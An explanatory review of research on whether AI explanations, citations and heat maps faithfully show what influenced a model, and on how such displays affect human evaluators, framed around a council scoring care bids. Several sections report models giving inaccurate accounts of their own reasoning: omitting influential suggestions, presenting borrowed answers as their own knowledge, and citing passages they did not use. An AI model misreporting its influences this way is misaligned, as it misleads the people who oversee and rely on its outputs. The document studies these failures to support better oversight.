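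To find out whether the suggestion affected the answers, the researchers also had each model answer every question four times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs, or didn't give it when the suggestion was present. They left out the few cases in between.

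| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, did so more often but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference.

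Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error. It is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves uncredited. GPT-5.5 credited 55 per cent of the first kind and left 77 per cent of the second kind uncredited:

> Balanced accuracy = (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66

A model that always wrote "none" would score (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50, and a model that always credited the suggestion or guessed would score the same.

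Most of the lines that read "none" were true, because the suggestions rarely swayed these models. A wrong suggestion was influential at most 6 per cent of the time on trivia and 12 per cent on misconceptions. But the line usually still read "none" when a suggestion did sway the model, which is the case an evaluator wants it for.

How often a model credits the inputs that influenced it also depends on the kind of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8 per cent of influential user suggestions but 92 per cent of influential answer keys in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), though there were only 40 such answer keys. A council that found its tool reliable in crediting one kind of input couldn't assume the same of another.

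### Training a model to credit its sources

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models to write the last line correctly. Each model first answered questions that came with extra information, which could be a user's suggestion, a passage, the output of a software tool or another AI's answer. The researchers also ran the models without the information to work out whether it had influenced the answers. They then replaced only the last line of the original response with a true one and trained the model on the corrected responses, without any labelling by hand.

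On the main test, which used user suggestions, training raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. This gain overstates how much the models learned, because a crude rule does nearly as well. Models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed them, so crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76–0.89. Among answers that agree, the rule can't separate those the suggestion influenced from the rest, because it credits the suggestion for all of them. On these answers, the three main trained models scored 0.69–0.82, which is a fairer measure of what the training added.

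The researchers also trained one model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning instead. Its reasoning did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50. The results were almost the same (0.73 and 0.50) when the training left out the last line of the examples, which had seemed the likely cause because it often still read "none" when the suggestion had been influential. So if the council's tool shows only a score and a short reason, training the model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning may not help the evaluator.

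One of the models trained on the last line still got about one response in six wrong. Annotators examined 50 of its false credits and 50 of its omissions. In 48 of the false credits, the model would have given the same answer without the information. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer taken from the information as its own knowledge. Training barely improved how models credited notes in the system prompt, and models trained on user suggestions alone became worse at crediting other sources. When a prompt contained two pieces of information that pointed to different answers, the three main models scored only 0.75 to 0.79. Nobody has tested a case like an eighty-page bid, which contains hundreds of pieces of information and whose score depends on several of them at once.

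Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning the model as the reference standard. A single extra run without the suggestion matched their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the run was one of the four used to produce the labels. If a colleague's remark is in the council's prompt, deleting it and rerunning the tool gives much better evidence of whether it affected the output than the tool's own account does.

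### Four planted words

Most tools only attach a page or passage number to each sentence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* tests whether that number depends on the passage's meaning or only on its wording.

The researchers gave a small open model five passages and a question, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, left the original source in place, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

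The citation moved in 14.0 per cent of cases on one set of questions with Wikipedia passages, and in 9.1 and 14.8 per cent on two others. On a set with ordinary web pages and longer answers, it moved in 2.9 per cent. The model, prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so the rate depends heavily on the material.

A moved citation is evidence only if the planted words caused the move, so the test needs a control run without them. In the main version, the control rate is zero by design. Without the four words, the model receives its original input and, because its output has no randomness, repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. In a second version, the researchers also swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, which might attract a citation by itself. They checked 1,987 such cases without the planted words, and the model cited the swapped-in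 passage in five of them.

A third version shows that a raw figure can be misleading. The researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and the new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. This high rate is not evidence that the planted words led the model to cite the passage, because the researchers had picked passages that the model already cited, and the rate in the control was 100 per cent.

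They also tested three search agents that other groups had developed from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably better at citing. The test would probably have caught a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. One agent was three points worse on the web pages. The rewards never depended on which passage a sentence cited, so there was little reason to expect progress. (The agents normally run their own searches, and here they had to use the five passages they were given.)

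### Why an earlier study found 57 per cent

Wallat and colleagues, who devised the planting test, reported much higher rates for Command R+, a larger model that its developer had trained to give answers with citations. It cited the planted passage in 57 per cent of cases when that passage was relevant but uncited, in 55 per cent when the answer had cited it for something else, and in 12 per cent when it was a random document.

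Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only new answers that repeated the original statement, which happened 63 to 70 per cent of the time. If none of the other answers cited the planted passage, the 57 per cent would fall to between 36 and 40 per cent of all cases, still far above 14 per cent. Their planted phrases were also shorter, often just a name such as "Emperor penguin", and they tested a different model. The results for random documents are much closer, at 12 per cent against 2 to 11 per cent in the later study. None of these figures is a general rate of false AI citations, though people may well quote the 57 per cent as one.

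The later study acknowledges a more charitable reading of the moved citations. The prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting, one of them did contain those words, so a model that cites it could be following instructions clumsily. The researchers didn't check by hand how often this reading fits.

Either way, the citation pointed to a passage that didn't answer the question. Something similar could happen in a bid even if nobody plants text in it. If Alder Care puts the phrase "staff continuity" in a heading on page 12, the tool may cite page 12 instead of the commitment on page 31. An evaluator who searches for the phrase will find it and may be satisfied. She has to read the paragraph to see that it contains no commitment.

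### Answers from memory with a citation attached

The planting test doesn't show how often a model already had the answer in memory. *Cited but Unused* measured this by replacing a value throughout the passages and asking again. Six open models still gave the original value in 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the cases the test could decide. The four largest included a citation in 89 to 100 per cent of these answers, about the same rate as for answers taken from the passages. So a reader couldn't tell where an answer came from by whether it had a citation.

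Within one family of models the rate rose from 1.2 per cent in the smallest to 13.3 per cent in the largest. Much bigger commercial models may therefore do this more often, but the researchers couldn't test them.

The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the value. For one model it was 4.6 per cent when they shifted dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they shifted them by more than a century. A model that ignores an absurd date is arguably showing good sense, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. (The same model, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, obediently wrote that Apple released it that year.)

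Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not tell which answers came from memory. *Cited but Unused* explains this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation is fair for ordinary use, but it doesn't fit the test, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. One model dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited passages that now gave 1952. A person would notice the conflict, so the software's failure there shows that it is weak at checking support, which is a separate problem from whether support can show that a passage was used.

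The researchers also compared ten ways of tracing an answer to its source. ContextCite, the random-removal method, did no better than chance on the one model tested (AUROC 0.51), probably because a model can often get the answer from another passage or from memory. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and their AUROC averaged 0.79. But they mostly detected what the model already knew. One model could have given 220 of its answers without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passage. If a tool flagged suspicious citations this way, fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

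The most useful result for the council may be that the model answered from memory in 13.2 per cent of the cases where it could produce the value unaided, and in 2.9 per cent of those where it couldn't. A promise on page 31 of an unpublished bid isn't in any training data, so the model has to get it from the bid. Memory is more of a concern for anything the model may have learned about Alder Care in general, such as its reputation, and a citation to the bid wouldn't reveal that influence.

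### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside an eight-billion-parameter model to see where its citations come from. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how this changed the probability that the model would open a citation bracket after its answer.

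The early layers detected that the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Middle-layer components passed this on, and late-layer components raised the probability of the bracket. Disrupting a single middle-layer component could remove more than 60 per cent of the effect, although no component could produce a citation alone. Strengthening the relevant components by a fifth restored over 90 per cent of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and hardly affected its answers.

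The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, so a correct answer followed by a correct citation doesn't necessarily mean that one led to the other.

The experiment supports this only in part. Matching names is a sensible way to spot a relevant document when the irrelevant ones are about something else. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention the capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't check whether the two processes share components. A bid also differs from these documents. Almost every page of Alder Care's bid is about Alder Care, so a tool that relied on matching names would have little help in choosing between page 12 and page 31.

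Researchers also disagree about how a model's stored knowledge affects its accuracy. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes the earlier view that errors often arise when the feed-forward layers, which store much of what a model learned in training, contribute too much and the supplied text too little. *FACTUM* (2026), however, found that strong activity in those layers went with correct citations. If this holds, a detector that treated such activity as a warning sign would wrongly flag correct citations.

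### Heat maps that ignored the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular heat maps for image models had very little to do with the model. Heat maps can therefore be poor evidence of which input was used, even though they look more direct than citations because software calculates them from the model's internals.

The main test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers. For example, if a tiny model multiplies one input by 3 and another by 1, then adds the results, a gradient map gives the inputs an importance of 3 and 1. If random numbers change the weights to 0 and 5, the map has to change too, or it isn't describing the model. A second test trains a model on shuffled labels, so that there is nothing sensible to learn, and again checks whether the map changes. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in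 Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were largely independent of the model, although both methods had done well on other measures.

Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the right label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. Some new methods still do badly on the first test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of the paper's own methods ranked the parts of the image almost exactly the same way after the researchers randomised the last three layers of an image model.

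For language models, it is more useful to test whether changing the highlighted words changes the output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) did this for 60 cases where a model had made a mistake. Changes guided by relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the model layer by layer, fixed all 60, while changes guided by a plain gradient map fixed 97 per cent. The gradient maps also highlighted more of the text, which would make them harder for an evaluator to use.

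Gradient maps did far worse in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), which looked for the parts of a conversation that had led a model to give an unsafe answer. Two gradient methods had AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than chance, while a probe reached 0.94, helped by training on similar cases. An evaluator looking at one of those gradient maps could not have told that the colours were close to random.

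The council can test a supplier's heat map by editing bids, even though it can't scramble the weights of a model it rents. It would take twenty old bids, weaken the most strongly highlighted commitment in each, and run the tool again. It would then restore that commitment, weaken one with little or no highlighting, and rerun the tool. If the scores fall about as often in both cases, the heat map doesn't show which commitments affect the score.

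### When support is enough

People who favour showing the evidence can reasonably reply to most of this that the evaluator's job is to judge the bid, and she doesn't particularly need to understand the model. If page 31 contains a firm commitment to keep the managers, that is a reason for a high score whether the tool used the page or found it afterwards. Likewise, if a colleague judges a bid on instinct and then finds the right paragraph, that paragraph is still good evidence.

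The reply works when the evaluator reads the passage and sets the score herself, as this group wants her to. She still needs a way to find what the tool left out.

This check works less well when software does it. On one set of answers to expert-written questions, the best of the eight automatic scorers that Ding and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.62. Average performance on other datasets was also a poor guide to which scorer would do best on a new one. A council that wants to automate the check would need to try several scorers on its own bids, with people deciding which passages support which claims.

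A citation that supports the stated reason is not enough when the tool's score stands without anyone judging the bid afresh, as it would for the 240 verdicts that the council's routing accepts. Suppose Alder Care and a smaller rival make the same promise about their managers and have equally thin plans for long absences. The tool gives Alder Care a 4 and cites the promise, but gives the rival a 3 and cites the absence plan. Both quotations are accurate and support the reasons beside them, so an evaluator who checked each bid separately would find nothing wrong. If the difference comes from the company's name, the council will find out only by swapping the names and running the tool again.

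## Do evaluators catch more errors when they see the artefacts?

Swapping names takes time and extra runs, and the evaluator has to score Alder Care's bid today. The artefacts might still help her notice that the bid deserves less than the tool's score of 4, even if they give the wrong reason for that score. Researchers test this by giving people the same task with different artefacts and counting how often they get it right.

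### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Most artefacts move people towards the AI's answer. This raises their accuracy where the AI is right and lowers it where the AI is wrong, so the average effect depends on how often the AI is right.

Suppose a display adds 15 points to people's accuracy where the AI is right and costs 25 points where it is wrong. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, the display does slightly more harm than good:

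> Change = 0.60 × 15 − 0.40 × 25 = −1 point

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the same display looks excellent:

> Change = 0.90 × 15 − 0.10 × 25 = +11 points

The display breaks even when the AI is right 62.5 per cent of the time (25 / (15 + 25)). A supplier could therefore test it on easy bids and accurately report better decisions, while a council with harder bids made worse decisions using the same display.

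Routing makes the problem worse. The council's tool is right on 80 per cent of its verdicts, so this display would raise the evaluator's accuracy by 7 percentage points if she checked them all. But the tool is right on only half of the 60 doubtful verdicts routed to her. On those, the display lowers her accuracy by 5 points, so she gives three more wrong scores than she would have unaided.

### Evidence without a verdict

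Jain and colleagues tested people in this situation, using the sentences on which their fact-checking AI had the lowest confidence. The AI had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the useful passages, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. Each person was in one of ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, eight saw different selections of the AI's output, and one saw two opposing arguments.

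The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of those sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

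(One caption in the paper gives 69.3 per cent for the unaided group, but only 67.3 per cent fits the other two figures in that row. The "about 45%" also follows from the rest of its row.)

Only search results with quoted evidence improved on unaided work by more than chance would explain. People shown search results without the selected quotations scored only 68.7 per cent. The small improvement in cases where the AI was wrong may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a decline, which is unusual in this kind of experiment.

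Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped most where the AI was right, by about 15 points, and hurt most where it was wrong, by about 16. This display therefore has no net effect when the AI is right about 53 per cent of the time. The AI was right somewhat more often than that on these sentences, so people still did slightly better than the unaided group, though by too little to rule out chance. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. A better model would improve results with the full display on average, but not necessarily on the cases where that model's confidence is low.

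Quoted evidence may help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find a good source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations came word for word from web pages. Jain and colleagues point out that they grouped the sentences by whether the verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was sound, so some of the "wrong" cases probably contained useful evidence.

Showing people two opposing arguments gave the lowest overall result, 64.9 per cent, though this was not clearly worse than giving them no help. The arguments neither helped nor misled people. People may have ignored them because the display had twice as much text as the next longest and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

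The researchers then collected several evidence-assisted ratings for each doubtful sentence and used the majority answer. With the AI deciding the other sentences, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when unaided people rated the doubtful ones. Some of this gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when practised people rated the doubtful sentences without assistance, accuracy on the whole set was 90.3 per cent.

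### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

Withholding the AI's final verdict helps less if the screen still shows answers. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on their eight safety-related tasks. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence figure. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

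| Help | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers with reasons | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Pre-filled subtasks | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

People corrected far fewer of the models' errors with either kind of help, but the overall figures changed little, and one improved. On these numbers, candidate answers break even when the model is right 69 per cent of the time, and subtasks when it is right 56 per cent of the time. The two models were right on about 65 and 63 per cent of the items, so candidate answers came out slightly behind and subtasks slightly ahead.

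People rarely spotted a better alternative in the candidate list, although the list was meant to help them do so. When the AI's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11 per cent of people who chose from the list picked the right one on the deception task, and 16 per cent on the task about sensitive replies. They couldn't see which candidate the AI preferred, and random guessing would have been right at least a third of the time. So the wrong answers, or the reasons beside them, must have appealed to people as well.

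The subtasks had a different problem. On cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96 per cent of them and left nothing blank in 86.5 per cent of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its work. This resembles a marking tool that fills in every box on the form and asks the marker to accept or edit the entries.

When a router chose between the model's answer and an assisted person's answer, most of the gains from assistance disappeared, because the router already used the model's answer in those cases. The losses were more persistent. Where the model was wrong, combined accuracy was 7.2 points lower when people saw candidate answers than when they worked unaided. With subtasks, it was 1.7 points lower, which could be chance.

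These figures are weaker evidence than those from the fact-checking experiment. The comparison is observational, so the people who had help may have differed from those who didn't. The assistants also worked without web search, unlike the benchmark models on two of the tasks. Accuracy on factual questions was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers, and poor answers probably account for some of that drop. The researchers also counted the model as wrong on an item if its stand-alone answer was wrong, but the advice on the screen may have been different.

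Both kinds of help also raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about the fair treatment of groups. People without help had done very badly on these questions and the models had done well, so moving towards the AI's answer was usually right.

### Questions on which written reasons worked

Written reasons had a mixed record before these experiments. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 review of the field by Vaccaro and colleagues as finding that people working with an AI frequently did worse than the better of the two alone, and that people found it harder to add anything when the AI was the stronger partner.

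The best recent evidence on the other side is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose six questions that the AI, ChatGPT-5, got right and four that it got wrong. Every student saw the AI's answer, and three of the four groups also saw something else.

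| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI where it was right | Corrected the AI where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations improved students' accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so showing them beats showing only the answer, however often the AI is right. Only the students who saw these explanations did better than the AI's own 60 per cent. The expert explanations, which came from the 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less.

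Each group had only 20 students. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show how the AI's answer alone affected accuracy. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction. One of the two is probably a copying error, so it is less certain that the groups differed in how often they corrected errors. Even with the best explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

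Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out which pattern of shapes completes a grid. Students working alone solved 24.6 per cent of them. With the AI's answer they solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and also seeing an explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no clear difference. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance. They may also reflect the different AI models used, since the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a small specialised model.

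In a separate experiment, 27 students saw the AI's output on these puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

### Showing the confidence figure

In the fact-checking experiment, low confidence figures apparently didn't make evaluators more careful, as people who want tools to display confidence hope they will. The AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less for all 280 sentences, and the screen described even 65 per cent as "low", so the figure was always a warning. People who saw the verdict with this warning still did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong.

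This doesn't prove that the figure itself did harm. People who saw the verdict alone showed no clear loss, but the researchers compared each group only with the unaided one. When they added the figure to the full display of evidence, reasoning and verdicts, accuracy on the answers the AI got right was 84 per cent instead of 86. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than the unaided group. Overall, the figure seems to have made little difference.

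Seeing the probabilities did not help the students on the law-school questions either. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the students could learn little from the figures.

On the visual puzzles, where the probabilities were more spread out, Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had used the probabilities to choose between the AI's answer and the student's. The software would accept the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the second, and otherwise keep the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when the students saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This favours using confidence to decide whose answer to accept, rather than displaying it. But the calculation reuses the answers of only 20 students, who had already seen the AI's prediction,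 so it needs a proper trial.

### Arguments for and against several options

Sekwenz and colleagues ran a trial of their evaluative assistant, which recommends no option, with 450 people in Germany. They asked participants to go through a feed of twelve social media posts, report the illegal ones and choose the law each had broken. Two posts were illegal. For participants with an assistant, the AI was right about one and, by design, wrong about the other.

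When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of people with the evaluative assistant chose the right law, against 46 per cent of those with a conventional assistant that highlighted one law and justified it. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0 and 86.7 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. If both differences are real, the evaluative assistant gives better results when the AI is right less than about 86 per cent of the time. The council's tool is right 80 per cent of the time, so an evaluator might gain about 2 percentage points of accuracy from this design.

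The result is more impressive because the evaluative assistant made the same mistakes. It gave relatively strong arguments for the wrong law and played down the others, showing only placeholder text for some of them. People still did better, perhaps because the screen didn't select an answer for them.

The benefit depended on the kind of mistake. The AI sometimes favoured a closely related law, such as the one on incitement instead of the one on hate speech, sometimes a law that was too broad, and sometimes an irrelevant one. The paper states that the advantage held for all three, but its odds ratios suggest there was none for irrelevant laws. The evaluative assistant multiplied the odds of a right choice by about 11 for closely related laws, but the multiplier for irrelevant laws works out at roughly 0.8. This makes sense, because people with the conventional assistant were already much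 better at rejecting an irrelevant law. Similarly, an evaluator would need little help to reject a reason about recycling under "staff continuity", but much more to see that a score of 4 should be a 3.

When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with the evaluative assistant and 204 with the conventional one. Users also had to explain their reports in writing, and trained annotators rated these explanations no higher than those of people who had no AI. The evaluative assistant therefore improved users' choices but not the reasons they gave, which matters to organisations such as British public bodies that may have to explain how a human reviewer reached a decision. The accuracy tests compared the two assistants only with each other, so they don't show that people are more accurate with either one than on their own.

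### Can the reader check the reason from the page?

Written reasons misled people in the fact-checking experiment but helped them on the law-school questions. This may be because a law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a gap in the AI's argument by going back to the text. A reader of a false claim about vitamins has to know the truth already or look it up.

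*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 205 people each saw 40 test questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and had ordinary explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had explanations that another model had written to be persuasive.

| Field | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
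|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, but trusted wrong answers much less in maths and logic, where they could follow the steps. About two-thirds of the time, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation, and in those cases their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished wrong answers from right ones much better, with average trust of 4.47 and 5.76 respectively.

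The most persuasive explanations generally used a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics. A good rationale summary for a bid would look much the same, so the evaluator can't tell from style whether a summary is sound.

Two results don't fit this explanation. People distrusted the wrong answers in politics and history, even though nobody can check a historical date from the question paper. They may have known more about those subjects. Written explanations also didn't help with the visual puzzles, even though everything needed was on the page. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people struggle to turn a verbal argument back into shapes and positions. Fan and colleagues measured trust rather than accuracy, so their results don't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

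A reader can also have the whole text and still lack a clear standard. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to label short news extracts as left, centre or right, first alone and then with a GPT-4o label and explanation. When the AI's label matched the reference label, the share of people's labels that matched it rose from 68 to 76 per cent. When the AI's label didn't match, that share fell from 26 to 18 per cent. The AI matched the reference about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out, with nineteen labels changing from a mismatch to a match and nineteen changing the other way. People's confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases.

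Longer explanations were associated with more changes of mind (37 out of 186) than one-sentence explanations (14 out of 186). The comparison didn't isolate the effect of length, because the two versions sometimes came with different labels. The reference labels were based on each publisher's general political leaning, so some of the AI labels counted as wrong may have been reasonable readings of the extract.

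A bid contains all three kinds of claim. The evaluator can check "Staff turnover last year was 9 per cent" against page 44, much as the students checked an argument. "The plan for covering long absences is brief" is more like the news labels, because she can read the plan but still has to decide whether it is too brief. "Nine per cent is low for home care" needs outside knowledge, and a confident sentence about it could mislead her as the medical explanations misled people.

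The students also had a few lines to reread, while the evaluator has eighty pages. A claim about the bid is easy to check only if the tool links it to the right page, so the written reason and the link probably work better together than either alone. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments changed only how easily people could check a reason. Cohen and colleagues note that their two tasks also differed in the AI, the style of explanation and the probabilities.

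### Warnings, pay, practice and judging first

Organisations often try to prevent overreliance by telling people to be careful. In the fact-checking experiment, people followed the AI's wrong verdicts despite several warnings that its information could be misleading. Paying for accuracy didn't prevent this either. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were right. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, unaided people were right 67.1 per cent of the time with the bonus and 61.4 per cent without it. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided.

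Practice changed which displays were useful. In a later round, participants from the same pool who worked unaided judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, quoted evidence no longer helped these more experienced participants, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy. A display that helps a new evaluator could therefore make her less accurate once she has more experience, so the council would need to repeat any test of the display as its staff improve.

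Another remedy is to have the evaluator score the bid before she sees the tool's verdict. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps can reduce overreliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing this one as a way to preserve people's corrections of the AI.

In two of the recent experiments, the AI influenced people even though they had judged first. The news readers kept 86 per cent of their labels, but their changes were as likely to move them away from the reference label as towards it. In the staged puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82 per cent of the time when they had been least sure of their own, and 36 per cent of the time when they had been most sure. Keeping confident first answers preserves mistakes as well as correct answers. The students were right 37 per cent of the time on their own and were told on screen that the AI was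 right about 76 per cent of the time, so many of them would have done better to switch more often.

Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so they can't show how much judging first helped. Judging first makes most sense where the evaluator is at least as good as the tool, as she may be on the doubtful verdicts routed to her. She has to read the bid first, which removes much of the time saving, but the council gets the record of her unaided score that it needs to measure overreliance.

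### Evidence from professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task. An official who has scored home-care bids for ten years knows more about the subject and might be better at noticing bad reasons, or might read less carefully when the reasons are good.

Research with doctors partly answers this question. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, report that radiologists who saw an AI's full step-by-step reasoning were more confident and finished their reports sooner, especially for abnormal X-rays. The radiologists also found the reasoning useful for checking the AI's errors, but their confidence and speed don't show that they caught more of them. The news readers also became more confident, whether or not the AI's label matched the reference. Citations had the familiar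 two-sided effect on the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues.

The council could run a small trial with its own staff. It would choose 40 old verdicts, 20 that the tool got right and 20 that it got wrong, for which an experienced panel has agreed the right score. One evaluator would score half of each group with the artefacts on the screen and half without, and a second would do the reverse. The council would compare accuracy with and without the artefacts, separately for the tool's right and wrong verdicts, and weight the two results by how often the tool is right in the work its staff actually check. One pair of evaluators would not be enough. If they gave the right score on 12 of the tool's 20 errors without the artefacts and on 8 with them, the difference could easily be chance, so the council would need more staff, more old bids or another council willing to share its results.
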